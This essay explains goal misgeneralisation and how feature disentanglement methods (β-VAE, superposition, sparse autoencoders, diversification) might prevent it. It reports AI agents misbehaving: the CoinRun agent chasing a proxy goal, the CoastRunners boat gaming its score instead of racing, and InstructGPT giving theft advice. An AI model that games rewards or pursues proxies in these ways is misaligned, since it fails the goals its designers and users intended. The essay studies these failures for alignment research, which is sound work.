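# Feature disentanglement as a route to avoiding goal misgeneralisation

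## Goal misgeneralisation and the features that cause it

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained machine-learning system keeps its capabilities in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. It can happen even when the designers rewarded exactly the behaviour they wanted. If the intended goal and some stand-in for it occur together during training, a system that follows the stand-in scores as well as one that follows the goal, and the difference shows only later, when the two no longer occur together. Feature disentanglement is one proposed remedy, which aims to separate the properties of the situation that the network has merged or ignored, so that designers can pick out the one they care about and tie the system's behaviour to it.

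The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the trained player ran past it to the end.

### The CoinRun experiment

The player in this experiment learned by reinforcement learning. A program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward after each action. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. In CoinRun, the observations are the pixels on the screen and the policy is a neural network.

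Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game from the Procgen suite. Procgen levels come from a generator, so an agent cannot do well by memorising a few of them. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives any reward. The researchers trained the agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, using a widely used algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents, without further training, on levels with the coin in a random accessible place.

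In the test levels, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. This happened across several training runs with different random starting points. An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often a player would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. The trained agent missed somewhat less often than that, so it may have been weakly drawn to the coin. A replication by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests an even weaker attraction. They trained CoinRun agents with a different algorithm and found that, averaged over ten runs, the agents collected nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

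"Go to the end of the level" could mean going to the wall at the end or moving right. To find out which mattered, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached it, the agent kept moving right and passed through. The training algorithm also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood at the wall, before passing through, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference. One training run had therefore produced two proxies for the coin, moving right in the part that chooses actions and being at the wall in the critic. Separating "coin" from "wall" would not be enough to repair such an agent, because "coin" would also have to be separated from "rightwards".

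### Features, distribution shift and spurious correlation

Here, a feature is any property of the input that a system's output could depend on, such as the presence of a coin, the distance to the wall or the colour of an object. The intended feature is the one the designers want behaviour to depend on, which in CoinRun is the coin. A proxy feature, such as the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun, coincides with the intended feature in training but not always afterwards.

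The later separation of correlated features is a case of distribution shift, a change between training and use in what kinds of situation occur and how often. Most shifts are harmless to a given system. In goal misgeneralisation, the harmful shifts are those that break a correlation the system learned to rely on.

Such a correlation is often called spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates the ordinary statistical sense of the term with the tide and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not directly change the light. In CoinRun, the correlation likewise comes from a third factor, the generator's rule for placing the coin. As long as that rule puts the coin at the wall, reaching the wall predicts reward but does not produce it.

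Spurious correlations were familiar in image classification well before the CoinRun experiment. Shah and colleagues collect several cases from the literature and redescribe them as goal misgeneralisation. One classifier of skin lesions was more likely to label an image malignant if it contained a ruler. Another, deliberately trained on wolves photographed only in snow, labelled any picture containing snow "wolf" and any other picture "husky". The redescription is a little strained, since a classifier that outputs one label does not pursue anything over time. But as in CoinRun, the data in these cases paired an intended feature with a proxy feature.

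### A definition with two rewards

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give the definition in a compact form. Let $R$ be the true reward, the one the designers intend and use in training, and $R'$ some other reward. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of training environments and $\mathcal{E}'$ a set of new ones. Write $\pi^{R}$ for a policy that earns as much $R$ as possible on average, and $\pi^{R'}$ likewise for $R'$. An agent with policy $\pi$ undergoes goal misgeneralisation if there is an $R'$ such that

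$$\text{in } \mathcal{E}: \quad \pi \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ and } \ \pi \approx \pi^{R'}$$

$$\text{in } \mathcal{E}': \quad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \ \text{ but } \ \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R}$$

$R$ is called the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective. The first line means that in training the agent behaves like a near-optimal pursuer of either reward. The second means that it still behaves like a near-optimal pursuer of $R'$ in the new environments, where pursuing $R$ would require different behaviour. In CoinRun, the agent receives $R$ when it first touches the coin and $R'$ when it first reaches the right-hand end.

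The definition sets no threshold for "approximately". The original version, by Langosco and colleagues, compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. The first is that the agent is trying to maximise some reward, and the second is that it is a "device", a fixed set of reactions with no aim. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation than under the second. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls this definition semi-formal because it makes goal-directedness precise but leaves "low reward" undefined.

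The method also takes a lot of computation, and the researchers acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. They computed the two probabilities only for a grid of 20 by 20 squares, on paths they constructed to represent each kind of behaviour. As hoped, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the misgeneralising paths came from an agent, and 0.067 for paths that followed a memorised route and otherwise wandered at random. For CoinRun itself, the conclusion is based on watching what the agent does, on the comparison with an invisible coin and on the permeable wall. That is decent evidence for a game with one coin and one exit, but similar evidence would be harder to gather for a system with many possible aims.

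### Loss of capability and wrongly specified rewards

Many systems stop doing anything sensible in new situations, which is a loss of capability. One agent that Shah and colleagues examined shows both this failure and goal misgeneralisation. It moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at first. In training, it is often accompanied by a scripted bot that visits the spheres in the correct order, and it learns to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they kept the view normal but used a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the bot around the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its past rewards.

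The second failure did more harm. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores near zero in this game, while the competent follower scored well below zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) applies the same distinction to an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that scores those outcomes. Better predictions would ordinarily fix incompetence, but if the scoring part is biased, they make the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome. A general improvement in robustness may therefore be useless or harmful in this case.

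Shah and colleagues build this distinction into their definition. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that getting it to do so would take only a little tuning compared with learning the task from scratch. They describe this account of capability as provisional.

A wrongly specified reward is a different fault from goal misgeneralisation, and it lies with the designers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the usual example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The people who trained the agent wanted its boat to finish the race ahead of the others, and used the game's score as the reward. The targets that give points were placed so that a boat could score highly without finishing the course. The agent learned to do this and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

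The two faults have opposite effects on the reward an agent receives. The CoastRunners agent received a high reward while failing at the race. The CoinRun agent received little reward in the test levels, although the reward was the same one used in training and was correctly specified. The difference matters for disentanglement because separating features can at best connect behaviour to what the designers were trying to reward, and does not correct a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour.

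*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur in one system. Outside games, it may be hard to tell which has occurred. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which nevertheless gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful requests, so the goal of giving informative answers worked about as well as the intended goal. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded the advice. Shah and colleagues do not decide between these explanations.

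### Complete and incomplete correlation

How badly a proxy can mislead depends on whether it and the intended feature ever appeared separately during training. CoinRun has four possible situations.

| | At the right-hand end | Elsewhere in the level |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent touches the coin** | Occurs in training; pays 10 | Never occurs in training; would pay 10 |
| **Agent does not touch the coin** | Never occurs in training; would pay 0 | Occurs in training; pays 0 |

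Two of the four cells are empty in the original experiment, so the spurious correlation is complete and no training episode separates the proxy from the intended feature. "Reward comes from the coin" and "reward comes from the end of the level" fit the training data equally well, which is called underspecification. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes the same situation for a classifier trained on pictures of cows only on grass and camels only on sand. A rule that uses only the background makes no errors on this data. Testing on held-out data will not reveal the problem, because those pictures pair animals and backgrounds in the same way. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show that the rule is wrong.

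A correlation between two features is incomplete if even a few training episodes break it, and complete if none do. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases because they need different remedies. When the correlation is incomplete, a method can look for the labelled examples that break it and give them more weight. A complete correlation has no such examples, so the information needed to tell the features apart has to come from somewhere other than the labels. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) states that a model can distinguish the features only if its training set contains samples in which the spurious correlation fails.

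But such samples don't guarantee that the network learns the true goal, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that do distinguish the two, and scale rewards so that the total for a level runs from 0 to 1. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so on average it falls short of the best policy by no more than $\alpha$. Real training stops at a policy within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, so if $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training can stop at the proxy-following policy. This shows only that the wrong goal can survive training. How often it does depends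 on what the network learns easily. In CoinRun, though, moving the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

Shah and colleagues describe an incomplete correlation that did mislead an agent. In a small grid world, the agent gains a point for each apple it eats and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always worth having. The tests lasted 200 steps, long enough that the agent often destroyed every monster, and it then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Throughout training, the agent had received points for apples and never for shields, so it had evidence against "shields are good". Its behaviour fell between the two goals, as it took more shields than an agent trained on the long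 episodes but did not always prefer them to apples.

### Two examples without a game

The definition of goal misgeneralisation does not require reinforcement learning or even a neural network. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten sample dialogues about simple sums with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. In each sample, the computer asks for the values of the unknowns and then gives the answer. For new sums with one or three unknowns, Gopher produced the right number of questions. For 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had replied, even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. In the ten samples, the start of the dialogue had always coincided with the presence of unknowns. Gopher's replies fit the goal of asking at least one question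 before answering.

Their other example is an assistant that books flights for a woman called Alice. The assistant scores each flight by a weighted sum of cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night, and it searches for weights that reproduce Alice's past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most. The assistant has seen her make two choices, and she took a non-stop flight both times. The weights 1, −5 and 2 also reproduce both choices. An assistant with those weights avoids stops, as Alice does, but it prefers expensive flights and night flights. In a new list without the old pattern, it picks the flight that Alice would like least.

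In this example, the assistant learns the wrong goal even though its programmers supplied the three features as separate numbers. Separating the features lets someone ask for a lower weight on cost, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be.

### What "goal" means

Shah and colleagues say that a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if the model can be viewed as performing some task well there, even if it has no internal representation of the goal. They take this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining a thing's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. Several goals may fit the same behaviour. For example, "move right" and "touch the end wall" both described the CoinRun agent's behaviour until the wall became permeable.

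*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a stronger notion, the internally represented goal, which requires something inside the network that scores outcomes. The weaker notion is enough to define goal misgeneralisation, and there is some evidence that it describes a real pattern in agents' behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes, then trained some of them on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. If an agent has something like consistent preferences, one score per object should predict its choice between any pair. Scores fitted on part of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs,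 although training had not constrained such choices.

The evidence is less settled on which feature carries over. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. The experiments used different objects and training, and neither result supports a general rule. Both fit the looser expectation that networks favour whichever predictive feature is easiest for them to learn, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

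A behavioural definition of goal misgeneralisation also omits information that disentanglement needs, namely whether the network encodes the intended goal. The CoinRun critic gave the same value estimates with and without a coin in view. It may have had no encoding of the coin, or it may have encoded the coin without using it. Both cases produce the same behaviour, but only in the second does the network already contain a feature that the behaviour could be tied to.

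## Three meanings of disentanglement

Researchers use "disentanglement" for three kinds of separation. In the first, a representation, the list of numbers by which a network encodes an input, has one coordinate for each factor that produced the data. In the second, a network's activations contain a distinct direction for each feature, even where no single neuron corresponds to it. In the third, researchers train several predictors that each rely on a different feature. A method that separates coordinates may do nothing to separate predictors, and each kind of separation needs its own extra information.

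One example is 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated pictures that each show one object in a room. According to the blog post *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, six factors determine each picture: the colours of the floor, the wall and the object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. These factors vary independently in the original set. Goal misgeneralisation corresponds to a harder version, in which the object's colour and shape always vary together.

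### Coordinates that match the factors

The oldest of the three meanings assumes that some process first draws a list of factors $v = (v_1, \dots, v_K)$ and then produces an image $x$ from them. Disentangled representations have no single accepted definition, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. The shared idea is that a change in one factor, such as an object turning from red to blue, should change one coordinate of the representation and no others.

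Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, proposed a way to learn such coordinates without labels. Their method modifies the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image and rebuilds it. For each coordinate $z_i$, or latent, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. A random draw from the corresponding normal distribution gives the value of $z_i$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from these values. Training maximises

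$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

In the first term, $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over latents for the image $x$, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the original image. The term is high when the rebuilt image is close to the original. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the encoder's distribution with a fixed one, $p(z)$, in which the latents are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Each latent contributes

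$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2\right),$$

which is zero when $\mu_i = 0$ and $\sigma_i = 1$ for every image, so that the latent carries no information. To carry information, the encoder has to spread the means apart or shrink the standard deviations, and either change increases the divergence. The number $\beta$ sets the price. At $\beta = 1$ the method is an ordinary variational autoencoder. Higgins and colleagues used values from 5 for pictures of chairs to 250 for photographs of faces.

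It isn't obvious why a heavier penalty on information should separate the factors. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) show that the divergence, averaged over the data, is the sum of three parts: the information that the latents carry about the image, the total correlation, which is zero only if the latents are statistically independent across the whole data set, and the distance of each latent's own distribution from the fixed one. They attribute the β-VAE's success to the penalty on total correlation, and in their variant $\beta$ multiplies only that part. But independence cannot be the whole explanation. Higgins and colleagues note that older statistical techniques, such as principal component analysis, also produce independent coordinates, which generally do not match the factors.

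In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) suggest that the match arises because a model penalised for passing on information does best by first encoding whatever most improves the rebuilt image. They tested this on pictures of white shapes on a black background, using a simplified model that received the true factors and could pass on only a limited amount of information about them. They gradually raised the limit from 0.5 to 25 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 5 nats, the model encoded only the shape's horizontal and vertical position. It began to encode size at around 6 nats, and the rebuilt images had the right shape at 15.4 and the right rotation at 23.8. Different factors therefore need different precision. Because the β-VAE's encoder adds noise to each latent separately, it can give two factors different precision only by putting them in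 different latents. The explanation works less well for factors that improve the image equally. Horizontal and vertical position received equal shares of the information at the low limits, so this mechanism alone would not stop those two coordinates from mixing.

Scoring a representation requires data with known factors. Chen and colleagues proposed a common score, the mutual information gap:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}};v_k)-\max_{j\neq j^{(k)}} I(z_j;v_k)\Big).$$

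Here $I(z_j; v_k)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much a latent reveals about a factor, $j^{(k)}$ is the latent that reveals most about factor $k$, and $H(v_k)$ is the factor's entropy, which is the upper limit on that mutual information. Each factor contributes the difference between its highest and second-highest mutual information, divided by its entropy. If one latent fully determines the object's colour and the others are unrelated to it, colour contributes 1. If the two most informative latents are equally informative about colour, it contributes 0, however much they reveal. Other scores exist, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that they do not always agree about which representations are disentangled.

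### Why unlabelled data cannot identify the factors

Even with perfect training and unlimited images, a method that sees only images cannot in general find the true factors. Two factors are enough to show why. Suppose that $v_1$ is the object's hue and $v_2$ its size, and that the two are independent with mean 0, variance 1 and a normal distribution. Their joint density is

$$p(v_1, v_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{v_1^2+v_2^2}{2}\right).$$

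It depends only on $v_1^2 + v_2^2$, the squared distance from the origin, so a plot of many draws is a round cloud. Now rotate the cloud by an angle $\theta$:

$$u_1 = v_1\cos\theta - v_2\sin\theta, \qquad u_2 = v_1\sin\theta + v_2\cos\theta.$$

A rotation preserves distances and areas, so the new pair $(u_1, u_2)$ has the same density as the old pair, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent.

Let $g$ be the process that turns hue and size into an image, and let $g'$ be the process that takes $(u_1, u_2)$, rotates it back to $(v_1, v_2)$ and applies $g$. Drawing $u$ from the round cloud and applying $g'$ gives the same images, with the same frequencies, as drawing $v$ and applying $g$. But if the rotation is 45 degrees, $u_1 = (v_1 - v_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so changing only the hue changes both coordinates of $u$. A representation that is disentangled with respect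 to $v$ is therefore entangled with respect to $u$, and the images contain no evidence about which pair is the real one.

Locatello and colleagues prove the general result for any number of factors above one, as long as the factors are independent and have a probability density, which need not be normal. Their proof converts each factor to a uniform variable and then to a normal one, rotates the result so that every coordinate mixes with every other, and reverses the conversions. This gives infinitely many alternative sets of factors with the same distribution as the originals. In each set, almost every change to one original factor alters all of the new ones. In a later summary, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress that even infinitely many images would not help.

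The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that a method can use. It rules out unsupervised disentanglement unless there are assumptions about both the model and the data. Labels for a few images would count as supervision. The β-VAE's separate noise for each latent is an assumption about the model, and it helps only if the true factors differ in how much they matter for rebuilding the image.

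In practice such assumptions proved unreliable. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods related to the β-VAE on seven data sets, with 50 random starting points for each setting. Method explained on average 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. The researchers found no way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels. When they applied the best setting from one data set to another, judging by the same score, it did at least as well as a random choice in only 59.3 per cent of trials. Higher scores also did not reliably reduce the number of examples a later classifier needed, though the researchers advise caution about this finding because few of the models had disentangled the factors well.

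### Features as directions in activation space

A network trained to classify images or predict text has no coordinates reserved for factors, but it may still encode features in an orderly way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a feature as a direction in activation space, the space with one axis for each neuron in a layer. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the layer's activation is

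$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots + x_nW_n.$$

Disentangling the features then means finding the directions. Unlike the β-VAE, this approach does not require features to be statistically independent. It also does not require a feature to line up with a neuron. Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with $n$. Features whose directions overlap interfere with one another, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too. If each feature is usually absent, this interference is rare, and the benefit of representing more features can outweigh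 it.

They demonstrated this with a small network that compresses a list of $n$ made-up features into $m$ numbers and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity, the share of the time a feature is absent. When all the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80 per cent sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

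Suppose an opposite pair of features shares one dimension, the first with direction $+1$ and the second with direction $-1$, and $b = 0$. If only the first is present, with strength 1, then $h = 1$. The decoder computes $(1, -1)$, and ReLU turns this into $(1, 0)$, which is correct. If both are present with strength 1, they cancel to give $h = 0$, and both are lost. The scheme therefore depends on the two rarely occurring together.

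These experiments used tiny networks and artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. Superposition is also not the only proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which they arise incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity.

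### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. In its standard form it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

and training minimises

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j.$$

The list $f$ usually has many more entries than $h$, so it can represent more features than $h$ has dimensions. The squared error keeps the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ close to the original. The sum, known as an L1 penalty, pushes most entries of $f$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry $f_j$ measures how strongly that feature is present in the current input. The columns have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the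 penalty by making the entries smaller and the columns longer. After training, researchers inspect the inputs that make an entry large and try to name what those inputs have in common.

The method relies on a result from compressed sensing. In general, a long list of numbers cannot be recovered from a shorter one, but it often can be if nearly all the numbers in the long list are zero. A sparse autoencoder has to find the directions as well as the strengths, and training it to do this relies on the assumption that the sparsest good explanation of the activations is the true one.

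That assumption may not hold when features are correlated. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes feature absorption, which can occur when one concept always implies another. The autoencoder can use one fewer active entry by merging the two, but the merged entry then represents an irregular mixture of concepts. *Feature Hedging* (2025) demonstrates another failure, in an autoencoder that is too narrow. The autoencoder had a single entry for two features. The second feature could occur only with the first, and did so 20 per cent of the time. The learned direction should have matched the first feature, but it also included a component of the second about a quarter as large. Mixing the two features reduced the squared error, and raising the L1 penalty did not remove the mixture.

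### Separate hypotheses

The third meaning concerns what a system does with its inputs, regardless of its internal encoding. Suppose several predictors $f_1, \dots, f_k$ all label every training example correctly but differ on some other inputs. Each is a separate hypothesis about what the labels depend on. For the pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, one predictor could use the animal and another the background. Training a set of predictors to agree on labelled data and differ on unlabelled data is called diversification, and the method of Lee, Yao and Finn is an example.

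Each predictor may be a complete network whose neurons mix animal and background features. It counts as separate from the others because its answers differ from theirs. Conversely, giving each feature its own coordinate does not guarantee a correct predictor, as the flight-booking assistant example shows.

Separating hypotheses has an advantage for avoiding goal misgeneralisation, because designers want to control behaviour and a hypothesis is already a candidate for that behaviour. It is also easier to check. Running two predictors on a picture of a cow on sand shows directly whether they disagree, whereas checking a direction in activation space requires an argument about what the direction represents.

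### When colour and shape always coincide

Suppose now that every object in the training pictures is either a red cube or a blue sphere, in equal numbers, and that the designers want a classifier that detects cubes. Colour and shape are perfectly correlated, so these pictures alone do not determine two separate features under any of the three definitions, though further information can make the two distinguishable under each.

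In these pictures, colour and shape are a single factor with two values for a method that matches coordinates to factors. One latent that distinguishes red cubes from blue spheres is enough to rebuild both properties. Separate latents for colour and shape would always agree, giving a total correlation of one bit, while a merged latent has none. The β-VAE's penalty therefore favours merging them. Higgins and colleagues allowed for this, since they aimed to separate only independent factors and let dependent ones stay entangled. According to earlier work cited in *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026), methods that assume independent factors fail to prevent entanglement when the factors are correlated, and may even be biased towards it.

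The mutual information gap also gives misleading scores on the same pictures. The merged latent contains all the information about colour and shape, and no other latent contains any, so both factors contribute a perfect 1. In the properly separated representation, the colour and shape latents are equally informative about each factor, so both factors contribute 0. The score is sensible only when computed on pictures in which colour and shape vary separately. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* notes more generally that correlated factors have no commonly used definition of disentanglement and no metric.

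Labelling the same pictures does not help here, because colour labels and shape labels would divide them in the same way. The missing information has to come from pictures of blue cubes or red spheres, or from knowledge of how the factors work. For example, a designer who knows that converting a picture to greyscale removes colour and preserves shape can make pictures that show a shape without its usual colour. When factors are correlated but still sometimes vary separately, methods can assume a weaker condition than independence.

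A network can give two features separate directions even when they always occur together, but only if it has learned both. Elhage and colleagues trained their small network on three pairs of features in two dimensions. The two features in a pair were always present or absent together. When the features were present less than about 5 per cent of the time, all six had their own directions, with the two in each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, the pairs collapsed one after another into single directions. For each collapsed pair $a$ and $b$, the network represented $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and discarded $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$.

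In that experiment, the strengths of the two partners still varied independently between 0 and 1, so the difference between them carried some information. The difference works out to one eighth of the pair's mean squared strength. If red and cube are present or absent together, with no variation in strength, the difference is always zero and a network loses nothing by discarding it. Earlier training on broader data that includes red spheres and blue cubes can supply the missing information, which makes it useful for the network to keep two directions.

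Even then, a sparse autoencoder trained only on red cubes and blue spheres would probably merge colour and shape. If the directions for red and cube are at right angles, each with length 1 and strength 1, two entries of $f$ rebuild the activation at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single entry halfway between them, with strength $\sqrt{2}$, rebuilds it equally well at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The autoencoder therefore needs activations from inputs in which the features occur separately. Those inputs need no labels, but a person still has to work out which entry stands for shape.

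A network can also keep two features separate at one stage and mix them at the next. Chew and Wang studied pictures that join a photograph to a handwritten digit, where the label depended on the photograph but the digit was correlated with it. They replaced either half with one from another picture and measured how much the classifier's output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9 per cent of the effect. Individual positions in the network's final image maps responded almost entirely to one half or the other, but the next step averaged over all positions and blended them. Retraining only the last layer, on a small data set without the correlation, raised the photograph's share to 81.6 per cent, and retraining with a learned weighting of positions instead of the average raised it to 95.2 per cent. The learned weighting relied on the photograph and the digit occupying different places,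 which the colour and shape of one object do not.

For separate hypotheses, the unlabelled pictures must include some red spheres or blue cubes. If a predictor depends only on colour and shape, there are exactly four ways to answer that fit the training labels:

| Hypothesis | Red cube (labelled) | Blue sphere (labelled) | Red sphere | Blue cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | yes | no | yes | no |
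| Cube | yes | no | no | yes |
| Red and cube | yes | no | no | no |
| Red or cube | yes | no | yes | yes |

"Red" and "cube" disagree on both of the new kinds of object, but so do "red and cube" and "red or cube". A method that only maximises disagreement therefore has no basis for choosing the first pair, which designers want, over the second, much as a method that uses only images has no basis for choosing hue and size over their rotated versions. It needs a further assumption, for instance that each predictor should output "yes" about as often on the new objects as on the old ones. Four hypotheses fit the labels when two features always coincide, and 64 fit when three do.

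Someone must also choose between the predictors. If the method has produced "red" and "cube", one label for a blue cube settles the choice. If all four hypotheses remain possible, a positive label for the blue cube rules out "red" and "red and cube", but a labelled red sphere is still needed to distinguish "cube" from "red or cube".

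## The argument from separated features to the intended goal

If training can produce one predictor that depends on the coin and another that depends on the end of the level, designers can choose the one that depends on the coin. The hope that such a choice could prevent goal misgeneralisation depends on four premises:

1. The system learns the wrong goal because a proxy feature predicts reward in training.
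2. Some procedure can separate the intended feature from the proxy.
3. Designers can then identify the intended feature with little extra information.
4. Designers can tie the system's behaviour to that feature, and the behaviour stays tied to it.

If all four are true, designers do not have to foresee every proxy or collect examples that break every correlation. But any one of them can fail while the others hold. A network might contain an accurate coin detector that nobody can find, or one that researchers can find but that does not affect the agent's behaviour.

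### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers behind the definition of goal misgeneralisation with two rewards, gives the fullest statement of this programme in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast. He uses "model splintering" to describe what happens when the features on which someone built a goal or a reward function break down. "Concept extrapolation" means extending the old concept beyond that point. Physicists did this with energy, which means something slightly different after relativity but is recognisably the same idea. Some concepts have more than one successor, as when the everyday notion of temperature led to both a precise physical quantity and the study of how people feel heat and cold.

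One of Armstrong's examples is close to CoinRun. A system receives reward for pictures of smiling people, which all have the word "happy" written on them, while pictures of unsmiling people have the word "sad". The system then gains the ability to change the text, and it produces unsmiling faces marked "happy". Facial expression and text had always matched, so the reward fit either one, but now they differ. He proposes that the system should then generate several candidates for what its reward was about, instead of continuing with the one it happened to learn.

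Armstrong has also written a formal account of splintering, in which a model of the world consists of features and a probability distribution over their values. For a gas, the features might be pressure, volume and temperature, related by the ideal gas law. A more detailed model describes the motion of individual atoms. Translating between the two models lets us compare their predictions. If these match exactly, the new model only adds detail, but if they differ, as they can when the gas contains several kinds of atom, the old model was partly wrong. Armstrong isn't sure that the formalism is useful, because it is general enough to describe toy cases in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. It does not determine which extrapolation to choose.

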